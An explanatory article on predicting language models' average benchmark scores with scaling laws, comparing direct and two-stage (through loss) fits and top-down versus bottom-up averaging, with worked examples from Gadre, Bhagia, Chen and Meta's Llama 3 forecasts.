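# Predicting the average score across many AI benchmarks: two-stage and direct scaling fits

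## Benchmarks, average scores and scaling laws

Large language models learn to predict text, and developers then judge them largely by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to predict its scores beforehand. They train a series of small models with the same recipe and increasing resources (a model ladder), fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extrapolate to a much larger model. Scaling laws work well for predicting how accurately a model predicts text, but their record on benchmark scores is mixed. Scores on single benchmarks often change erratically as models grow, and researchers disagree about how much averaging over many benchmarks reduces this problem and how best to predict the average.

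### Scores, averages and chance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each question in HellaSwag, for example, gives the start of a short scene and four possible continuations, one of which is correct. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. The error rate is one minus the accuracy.

An average score is the mean over a stated set of benchmarks, usually with equal weights, so that a benchmark of a hundred questions counts as much as one of ten thousand. The choice of set matters because a formula that predicts the average over one set may not predict the average over another. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, assembled a widely used set called CORE from 22 tasks on which even small models give a fairly steady signal. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training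 and on Downstream Tasks*, averaged the error rate over 17 tasks. They started with 46 and kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance on it by ten percentage points.

Chance enters because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If a is the accuracy and b the accuracy of random guessing, the chance-corrected score is

s = (a − b) / (1 − b)

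which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Take a model with these results on three invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Chance level | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 55% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Two options | 60% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Free answer | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Average | 48.3% | 25% | 0.30 |

The highest raw accuracy becomes the lowest score after correction. The correction also changes how much each benchmark counts in the average. One extra point of accuracy adds two points to the corrected score on the two-option benchmark, where noise also doubles, but only one point on the free-answer benchmark.

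Papers differ in how they correct for chance. *MuseBench* (2026) applies the correction question by question, because its questions differ in their number of options. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured the chance level of multiple-choice tasks instead of assuming it, by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) subtracts chance without rescaling, and the resulting scores still correlated better with the logarithm of model size than raw accuracy did. Corrected scores can be negative, because a model can score below chance. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard model 4.6 points below the chance level on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

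### Compute and loss

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The six is a rough count: about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. One of the standard sizes in *DataComp-LM* has 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

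The same compute can train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot. The token-to-parameter ratio, D/N, describes that split. Li and colleagues take 20 as their baseline, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found near-optimal in 2022. The best ratio depends on the recipe, though, and Chen and colleagues used 5 for their standard models. Developers often go far above the optimum because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to predict the scores of a model with about 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, a ratio of nearly 600. A formula with C as its only input gives the same prediction for such a model as for a compute-optimal one trained with equal compute. Forecasters therefore either hold the ratio fixed or put N and D into the formula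 separately.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one in eight gives a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 8 in this example. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent and proposes them as a shared measure of progress for AI developers. Validation loss is the loss on ordinary text that the developers kept out of training.

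Task loss measures a model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers. For HellaSwag, Bhagia and colleagues give the model a scene followed by its correct continuation and add up the loss on the continuation's tokens only. They then divide by the continuation's length in bytes to get bits per byte. If a model assigns a 40-byte continuation a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, its task loss is one bit per byte. Dividing by bytes makes it easier to compare models that split text into tokens differently. Chen and colleagues divide by tokens instead, so their task losses are on a different scale.

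### The power law for loss

When developers keep the recipe fixed and raise the compute, loss tends to follow a power law:

L(C) = E + aC^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The coefficient a sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α, which makes it easy to extend.

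The exponents are small. Chen and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.111 for standard models on one body of web text. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 23% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly 500 times the compute. Gadre and colleagues found that models with different token-to-parameter ratios lie on nearly parallel lines, so the ratio mostly affects the coefficient a.

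These fits extrapolate well. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using small models that together took about 1/300 of its compute. Chen and colleagues tested their law on a held-out run, meaning a model not used in the fit. It took eight times the compute of the largest model in the fit (an extrapolation factor of eight), and its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted.

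A trend over calendar time reflects changes in training recipes as well as compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a broken line to the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The fitted loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that.

### The logistic curve for scores

A power law of this kind cannot describe a score over its whole range, because accuracy starts at a chance level and cannot pass 100%. The common choice is a logistic curve, or sigmoid:

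S(x) = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

The floor f is the score of a very weak model, typically chance, and the ceiling c is the score of a very strong one. At the midpoint x₀, the score is halfway between f and c and changes fastest, and k sets how steep the curve is. The input x can be the logarithm of compute, or it can be a loss, in which case k is negative because scores rise as loss falls. According to *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024), Finnveden in 2020 and Owen in 2024 proposed sigmoids for scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument for this shape is loose. It is that weak models guess and strong models have almost no questions left to get wrong. This argument applies to individual benchmarks, and whether an average should follow the same curve is an open question.

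### Why loss is easier to extrapolate than accuracy

Accuracy measures only whether a model gives the right answer the highest probability. If the probability of the right answer rises from 5% to 20% but a wrong answer remains more likely, the loss on that question falls from 3.0 to 1.6 and accuracy stays the same. Much of the improvement in small models lowers the loss without changing accuracy.

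It is hard to forecast from scores near the floor of a logistic curve. With a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and steepness k, the score is 26.3% at a distance of 4/k below the midpoint and 28.6% at 3/k below it. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, luck alone moves a guessing model's score by about 1.4 points either way, so the two results are hard to tell apart. The forecast depends on telling them apart, because many curves with quite different midpoints pass through the same flat stretch. A ladder of small models may therefore provide plenty of information about loss but almost none about when accuracy will start to rise sharply.

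Researchers handle this partly by discarding data. Krajewski and colleagues exclude runs that score less than five points above chance from their main fit, because such scores are too noisy. Chen and colleagues drop five of the 22 CORE tasks before fitting, because scores on them were too close to chance or did not rise reliably with training. Question format also matters. Bhagia and colleagues have the model score the text of each answer separately, because models cannot pick a letter from a printed list of options until they have several billion parameters.

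Besides the noise near chance, tasks also respond differently to scale. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that while validation loss can fall smoothly, some tasks improve steadily, others level off, and a few get worse. Adding questions would reduce the noise but would not make scores rise on the tasks that get worse.

### The choices in building a forecast

A forecaster can predict an average score by fitting a curve to each benchmark and averaging the predictions, or by averaging the scores first and fitting a single curve to the result. The two methods can give different answers, because the mean of several logistic curves with different midpoints is not itself a logistic curve.

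The other decision is how to predict the score from compute. A direct fit uses one formula. A two-stage fit first predicts an intermediate quantity from compute, and then predicts the score from that quantity. The intermediate quantity can be a loss or a latent capability, which is a single number for a model's general ability that can't be observed directly but can be estimated from the model's scores on many benchmarks. Some forecasts of either kind use a model's release date instead of its compute.

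| | Fit each benchmark, then average | Fit the average itself |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | compute → each score → average | compute → average score |
| Two-stage, through loss | compute → loss → each score → average | compute → loss → average score |
| Two-stage, through latent capability | compute → capability → each score → average | compute → capability → average score |

Chen and colleagues' forecast is in the left column. They predicted the task loss for each of 17 benchmarks from compute, converted each loss into a chance-corrected score with a logistic curve, and averaged the scores. They then multiplied this average by 0.87, a factor fitted on the small models, to estimate the average for all 22 CORE tasks. For the held-out run, they forecast 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. Gadre and colleagues' method is in the right column. They predict validation loss from compute and the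 token-to-parameter ratio, then predict the average error rate from that loss. Krajewski and colleagues fit each benchmark directly.

Loss is a natural intermediate variable when one developer controls the whole series of models, but it is less useful for comparing finished products. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

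A latent capability reflects such gains because it is estimated from the scores themselves. For instance, GPT-5 scores 150 on the research group Epoch AI's index, and the later GPT-5.4 Pro scores about 159. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) similarly uses the standard benchmark results of many model families. These methods appeal partly because they require fewer resources. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the parameters of a conventional fit apply to only one model and one benchmark, and estimates properties of the individual questions instead.

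### Measuring the error of a forecast

The simplest measure of a forecast's accuracy is percentage-point error, the difference between the predicted and actual scores. Relative error divides that difference by the actual score. For several forecasts at once, researchers usually report either the mean absolute error or the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 points have a mean of 2 and a root-mean-square of about 2.6.

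The relative error of a forecast depends on whether the score is expressed as an accuracy or an error rate. If a forecast is 82% and the model scores 80%, the 2-point miss is 2.5% of the actual accuracy but 10% of the actual error rate, which is 20%. For a model that scores 20%, a 2-point miss is 10% of the accuracy and 2.5% of the error rate.

Gadre and colleagues calculate relative error by dividing the prediction error by the error rate. Bhagia and colleagues cite them for the measure but divide by accuracy, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable. Relative errors can mislead even within one paper. Krajewski and colleagues' direct fit missed by an average of 1.9 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.5 points on LBPP, a hard programming benchmark. Yet the relative error was 2.4% on ARC-Easy and 13.4% on LBPP, because accuracy on LBPP was so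 low. Reporting errors in percentage points avoids this problem, but readers need to know whether the scores are raw or chance-corrected. On a four-option benchmark, a miss of 3 raw points is a miss of 4 corrected points.

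## The case for predicting the average instead of each benchmark

Individual benchmarks respond to scale in very different ways, even within one family of models. Gadre and colleagues plotted the error rate on 46 tasks against validation loss. On ARC-Easy, the error falls smoothly as the loss falls. On a task about computer science algorithms, it drops in a step, and on MathQA, a set of math problems, it hovers around chance. The average should be easier to forecast because much of this irregularity is specific to individual tasks and fades when many tasks are combined.

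### Which errors cancel

Suppose a forecaster predicts one model's scores on n tasks. Each prediction has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors on any two tasks have correlation ρ. The error of the predicted average is the mean of the n errors, and its variance is

Var = (1/n²) [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

In the first bracket, nσ² is the tasks' own variances and the other term comes from the n(n − 1) pairings of one task with another. In the simplified form, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but ρ stays where it is. With σ = 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of the average's error is:

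| Correlation between task errors | 17 tasks | 100 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 points | 1.0 points | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 5.8 points | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |

Averaging cancels only errors that the tasks don't share, such as luck on a small set of questions or a sudden jump on one task. An error in the forecast of the loss doesn't cancel, because it pushes the predictions for all tasks in the same direction. A change in the training recipe between the small runs and the large one also causes shared error. If the errors on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3, going from 17 tasks to 100 barely reduces the error in the predicted average.

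Averaging can also smooth out jumps on individual tasks. If ten tasks each jump by 50 points, but at ten different amounts of compute, the average rises in ten steps of 5 points, which a smooth curve can fit. The average still jumps by 50 points if all ten tasks jump at the same compute.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance study, measured this smoothing on 134 long tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work on their own. It plotted scores against the time an agent had spent on a task, not against training compute. The curves for individual tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps. When the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the average of more and more tasks, the error of the fit fell steadily from one task to all 134. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours of the full average also predicted the rest of the 12-hour run with a root-mean-square error below one point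 for each of five models. Part of the smoothness comes from the scoring, because an agent's score at any moment is its best so far and can never fall. Scores plotted against model size can fall, since a larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one.

### Early forecasts

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used the published scores of eight OpenAI models, the largest of which was GPT-3. All eight were trained on 300 billion tokens. That was more than is efficient for the small models, so a trend over model size would have understated the gains from larger models trained on an amount of data suited to their size. Finnveden therefore fitted scores to the logarithm of the validation loss and used an existing scaling law to translate loss into compute. He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, corrected the scores for chance and gave each category equal weight in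 the average.

Most categories improved at similar, fairly steady rates, but arithmetic and word unscrambling stayed flat and then rose sharply. The data ended well before the point where a sigmoid would bend, so Finnveden extrapolated with both straight lines and sigmoids. He estimated that near-optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and thought them more likely than not after five or six.

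In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. HumanEval is a single benchmark, though its score is a mean over many problems. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen (2024) modeled performance on BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, as a function of compute, and could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. Gadre and colleagues point out that Owen's models differed in architecture, training code and data, whereas their own experiment held these fixed.

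### A controlled test

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text datasets: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The amount of training data ranged from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. To choose the small models, they searched 435 configurations and found four sizes that followed the trend of the best performers.

Their forecast has two stages. The first starts from a common formula for loss, in which parameters N and tokens D contribute separately but with the same exponent:

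L(N, D) = E + AN^(−α) + BD^(−α)

Writing M for the ratio D/N and using C = 6ND gives N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). Substituting these, with η = α/2, turns the formula into

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) C^(−η)

The second stage links the loss to the average error rate, Err:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants, and ε is the error rate the curve approaches as the loss becomes very high. Because perplexity is e^L, under this law the error falls below ε by an amount proportional to a power of perplexity.

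The largest RedPajama model serves as an example. It had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, so C is about 5.7 × 10²¹ and M is 20. The fitted loss law is

L = 1.84 + (212M^0.136 + 367M^(−0.136)) C^(−0.136)

which gives a loss of about 2.46. Putting that loss into the error law gives

Err = 0.857 − 2.21·exp(−0.715 × 2.46) ≈ 0.48

The researchers fitted the first law to five small models and the second to those five plus a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Training all six took about a twentieth of the compute used to train the larger model whose performance the laws predicted.

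The table gives the prediction errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, relative to the error rate. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. OpenBook QA is a set of science questions and is not one of the 17 tasks in the average.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBook QA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
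| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

Forecasts for single tasks were off by roughly 2% to 82%, with a median of about 17%. The forecast for the average was off by at most 2.94%, or about 1.4 percentage points at the error rate that the fitted law gives. The method also worked for a model of a different shape. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens, the forecast average was off by 3.6%. Developers often care more about which model will be best than about exact scores, and the forecasts also ranked models well. In Gadre and colleagues' test, the predicted and actual rankings of nine of the larger models had a correlation of 0.88.

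The 0.05% error for RedPajama, about 0.02 percentage points, is partly luck. One of the 17 tasks has only 32 questions, so changing a single answer moves the average by 0.18 points, nearly eight times the error. The errors in the two stages also seem to have offset each other. The loss forecast for this model was off by 0.7%, which alone would shift the predicted average by about half a point. "Within about 3%" describes the method's accuracy on these three models more fairly than 0.05% does.

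### Weak points in the test

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks by keeping only those on which a small model clearly beat chance. This rule excludes the tasks on which small models' scores are least informative, so the result doesn't help a developer who wants to forecast those tasks. The researchers left harder benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, to later work with models that clearly beat chance on them.

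Gadre and colleagues answer part of this objection in their appendix, where they repeated the forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter models with stricter and looser rules for selecting tasks. With all 46 tasks in the average, the relative error stayed below 3%. It stayed fairly stable even after they removed 40 tasks, and rose sharply only when fewer than six remained. The result therefore does not depend on the particular 17 tasks. The test with 46 tasks is easier in one respect, though, because a task on which every model guesses is trivial to predict and makes the average change less.

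A more serious weakness is that the predictions depend heavily on one model. When the researchers left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the relative error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, or about 5 percentage points. On RefinedWeb it rose from 2.94% to 15.79%, and on C4 only from 0.14% to 0.42%. Without that model, the error law has three constants to fit and five data points, and the target has about 280 times the compute of the largest model in the fit instead of 24 times. The improvement required much more compute, since the runs for the loss law took about 100 hours on an A100 chip and those for the error law took about 1,000.

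The same comparison contains some of the best evidence for predicting averages. Leaving out the largest model should make any forecast worse, and it did for the average on all three training datasets. But it improved eight of the twelve single-task forecasts. The error on HellaSwag for the RefinedWeb model fell from 82% to 6.5%, and the error on ARC-Easy for the C4 model fell from 29% to 0.9%. The error on OpenBook QA for the C4 model rose from 17% to 96%. Single-task forecasts that change this much, and usually get worse when the largest model is included, are not tracking a stable trend.

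Gadre and colleagues devised their curve for the average, and other methods may predict single tasks better. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models to extrapolate scores as a time series, without assuming a particular curve. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy had a mean absolute error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. Krajewski and colleagues' direct fits also missed by only one or two points on some single benchmarks. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that, with a handful of small runs and a simple curve, the average is much safer to predict than individual benchmark scores.

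### Fitting the average or averaging the fits

Choosing between fitting each benchmark and fitting the average resembles a long-standing choice in sales forecasting. Businesses can forecast each product and add up the results (bottom-up), or forecast the total and divide it among the products (top-down).

Kahn's *Revisiting Top-Down Versus Bottom-Up Forecasting* finds top-down forecasting better for the total and bottom-up better for individual products, and suggests that a hybrid may be the solution. The textbook chapter *Top-down approaches* describes top-down forecasts as quite reliable for totals and very useful where individual counts are low. A benchmark with scores near chance resembles a product that sells a few units a month, because noise hides the trend in both. However, according to OTexts' *Single level approaches*, a top-down forecast cannot use the features of individual series,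 and splitting the total according to historical proportions tends to give less accurate forecasts for the parts, since proportions change. For the same reason, a developer could not recover a HellaSwag score from a forecast average by assuming that HellaSwag keeps its usual distance from the mean.

For straight lines, the two methods give the same answer. Let x₁ to x_m be the logarithms of compute of m small models, with mean x̄, and let y_ij be the score of model i on task j. A least-squares line for task j predicts, at a larger compute x*, the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢy_ij, where

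wᵢ = 1/m + (x* − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σₗ(xₗ − x̄)²

If every task uses the same models, the weights are the same for every task, because they depend on the models' compute and not on their scores. Averaging the weighted sums over tasks then gives the same number as taking the weighted sum of the average scores. If a forecaster drops near-chance results task by task, the weights vary between tasks and the two results can differ.

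With curved fits, forecasting the average score can give a different result from averaging the forecasts for each benchmark, even when both use the same models. An invented example has two tasks and two small models, the second with ten times the compute of the first. The goal is to forecast the scores of a third model with ten times the compute of the second. The logistic curves run from 0 to 100%, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by a constant. On task A, the odds are 1 for the first model and 4 for the second, so the forecast odds for the third are 16, which is a score of 94.1%.

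| | First model | Second model | Straight-line forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 50% | 80% | 110% | 94.1% |
| Task B | 5% | 10% | 15% | 19.0% |
| Mean of the two forecasts | | | 62.5% | 56.6% |
| Forecast from the average | 27.5% | 45% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Both straight-line methods predict an average of 62.5%, although the line for one task predicts an impossible score of 110%. The logistic forecasts differ by 7 points. If each task follows its own logistic curve, 56.6% is correct and the fit to the average is too high, because it does not account for task A nearing its maximum score.

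Suppose noise moves task B's two scores by one point each, in opposite directions. The bottom-up forecast for the average is 53.7% if the scores are 6% and 9%, and 60.5% if they are 4% and 11%. The forecast from the average moves only between 62.3% and 65.3%. In this example, the bottom-up forecast is right on average but varies more than twice as much as the forecast from the average, which is wrong by several points. Which method is better depends on how noisy the weakest benchmarks are and how differently the tasks progress.

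Theory gives little guidance on which formula to use for the top-down curve. Krajewski and colleagues, who made a first attempt at fitting an average directly, remark that the correct formula for a mean of several benchmarks is not obvious. Published results also don't establish whether top-down or bottom-up forecasts are more accurate. Chen and colleagues' bottom-up forecast missed by about 0.3 chance-corrected points, in the same range as Gadre and colleagues' top-down results, but the two teams used different models, tasks and extrapolation distances.

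### What an average hides

Averaging benchmarks requires choosing weights, and the choice can change the shape of the trend. The GPT-3 data had ten arithmetic benchmarks, compared with a mean of about 4.5 per category, so arithmetic made up about a fifth of an average over all benchmarks. Its sudden rise made overall progress appear to speed up at the largest model. When Finnveden weighted the 11 categories equally, arithmetic's share fell to one eleventh and the acceleration became much less sharp. He considered equal weights better but hardly ideal, because one unusual set of analogy questions then counted as much as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight benchmarks.

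Weighting tasks equally has similar quirks. HellaSwag counts double because it appears twice among Gadre and colleagues' 17 tasks, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. Each question in the 32-question task counts 635 times as much as one in the largest task, which has 20,321 questions.

The choice of tasks also limits how far the average can move. Once models answer nearly everything correctly on half of the benchmarks, further progress on those benchmarks can barely raise the average. Replacing them with harder ones lowers the average even though the models haven't changed, so the developer has to fit the curve again.

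The most serious problem with predicting only the average is that it can hide a jump in a dangerous skill. Suppose one of 20 benchmarks tests whether a model can break into computer systems. If the score on that benchmark jumps from 10% to 70%, the average rises by 3 points, and small declines on other benchmarks could cancel even that. The average is predictable because changes on individual benchmarks offset each other, but for the same reason, a forecaster could predict it perfectly and have no warning of the jump.

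For this reason, forecasters who worry about particular abilities predict them separately. To estimate when AI agents would reach critical levels of capability, Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts in early 2025 for software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. They expected agents with the best available supporting software to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, around March 2026. They expected the same score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, around December 2026. A forecast of the average of the two scores would not have given either date. But the separate forecasts were imprecise, and the 95% interval for Cybench ran from April 2026 to April 2029.

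## Two stages through loss

A two-stage fit through loss splits the forecast into two easier problems. It first predicts the large model's loss, then estimates the score that usually goes with that loss. Meta used this method for Llama 3. Supporters of the method argue that it makes better use of small models than a curve fitted directly from compute to score.

### The reasons for going through loss

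In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters. On most benchmarks, a model needed more than 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to beat chance, which left only three data points for fitting a curve from compute to score. Loss, however, falls steadily from the smallest model up, so all 12 models help to fit the first stage. Measuring loss also takes little compute, because the model only processes a text and doesn't generate an answer.

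Their second reason is that compute alone does not determine a score. The score also depends on the token-to-parameter ratio and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. But models with equal loss tend to have similar scores, however they were trained.

If so, the second stage can use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run therefore has a higher loss than a shorter run planned to end there, and including it would distort the fitted relationship between compute and loss. But each checkpoint still pairs a loss with a score, so a single run can supply dozens of points for the second stage.

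The claim that equal loss means equal scores holds up well when models train on similar text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports results for models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and others on paraphrased text. For each task, a single curve from validation loss to score fit all the models. The claim is weaker when the training documents change. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares methods of selecting web pages for training, and the curve from task loss to accuracy varied so much that each method needed its own fit. Sharing a curve across model architectures may be safer, since Chen, Vegesna and colleagues did so and forecast the CORE average accurately.

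### The procedure

The developer first trains a model ladder, varying both the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D. For each benchmark, the developer measures every model's task loss and fits

L(N, D) = E + AN^(−α) + BD^(−β)

This is the usual formula for validation loss, applied to a benchmark's correct answers and with separate exponents for N and D.

Next, the developer fits a logistic curve, S(L), from task loss to accuracy. Finally, the developer puts the target's N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into S(L).

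Suppose the fits for an invented four-option benchmark are

L = 0.50 + 40N^(−0.25) + 60D^(−0.25)

S = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.75)))

The table shows three of the ladder models and the target, which has 140 times the compute of the largest of them.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 billion | 4 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.075 | 27.8% |
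| Medium | 0.4 billion | 20 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.942 | 34.6% |
| Large | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.832 | 48.0% |
| Target | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.689 | 73.6% |

The small model is barely above chance, but its loss is as informative for the first stage as anyone else's.

Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. A small error in the loss changes the score by that error times the slope of the logistic curve, which is greatest at the midpoint. For a curve with steepness k, floor f and ceiling c, the slope there is k(c − f)/4, which in the example is 1.9 points of accuracy for each 0.01 of loss. A 3% error in the forecast loss for the target changes the forecast score by about 3.5 points.

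Chaining the two fits also caps the predicted score. However large the model, its predicted loss never falls below E, so its predicted score never rises above S(E). In the example, S(E) is 94%, although the logistic curve itself goes up to 100%.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* forecasts an average by repeating the procedure for ten benchmarks and taking the mean, using 53 models per training dataset. It estimates the uncertainty in the forecast average by refitting the curves thousands of times on random resamples of the results.

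### Llama 3's forecast

Meta used a version of this procedure to forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model, which was released in 2024 and has 405 billion parameters. Its researchers trained small models with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. At each budget, they tried several model sizes and estimated which would give the lowest loss. Training the 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest of these budgets.

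In the first stage, they fitted a linear relation between training compute and the task loss of these compute-optimal models. In the second, they fitted a logistic curve from task loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs. Llama 2 was trained on a different mix of text and used a different tokenizer, so this stage assumed that models from either generation with the same task loss would have the same accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the final score.

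That is a very long extrapolation, but it covers only one model and one benchmark, and it relied heavily on the older Llama 2 models for points on the upper part of the curve, where the small runs had none. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried Meta's method on their own small models, without an older family, and it did not predict their larger models well. They attribute the difference to Meta's extra data and the greater compute of its small runs.

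### A ladder for 1% of the compute

Bhagia and colleagues also worked without older models. Their ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The 16 runs took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run.

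For the second stage, they used about 1,400 data points from final models and checkpoints. They discarded the first tenth of each run as too noisy and smoothed the rest with a moving average over five checkpoints. These points provide much less information than 1,400 separate models would, since neighboring checkpoints are nearly identical.

The table gives their errors in percentage points. It also includes a variant that replaces each benchmark's task loss with the loss on C4, a general collection of web text. Noise is the standard deviation of the task loss divided by its mean, over the last ten checkpoints of a ladder model with about a billion parameters.

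| Benchmark | Questions | Noise | Task loss: 7B | Task loss: 13B | C4 loss: 7B | C4 loss: 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.26% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.09% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.19% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 0.23% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 0.56% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0.34% | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
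| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.66% | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.40% | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Mean error | | | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

With task loss, the forecasts for the first four benchmarks were within about 2 points. On the other four, they missed by 6.9 points on average.

Averaging the forecasts would have helped only partly. Both ARC forecasts were too low, by a total of 18.4 points for the 7B model. The other six errors add up to 12.1 points, ignoring their direction. The forecast of the eight-benchmark average would have been 0.8 points too low if those six forecasts were all too high, and 3.8 points too low if they were all too low. For the 13B model, the corresponding range is 1.1 to 4.2 points.

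### Why four benchmarks were harder

Bhagia and colleagues attribute the larger errors mainly to noise. The four benchmarks with the steadiest task loss are also the four with small errors. Across ten benchmarks, they report a correlation of 0.82 between noise in the loss and second-stage error. Much of that correlation comes from Winogrande, one of two benchmarks they left out of the main test for being noisy. Without it, the correlation in their published figures drops to about 0.3.

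They also point to small test sets. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, while MMLU and HellaSwag have more than 10,000 each. But size can't be the whole explanation, since PIQA and Social IQa have fewer than 2,000 questions each and were easy to predict.

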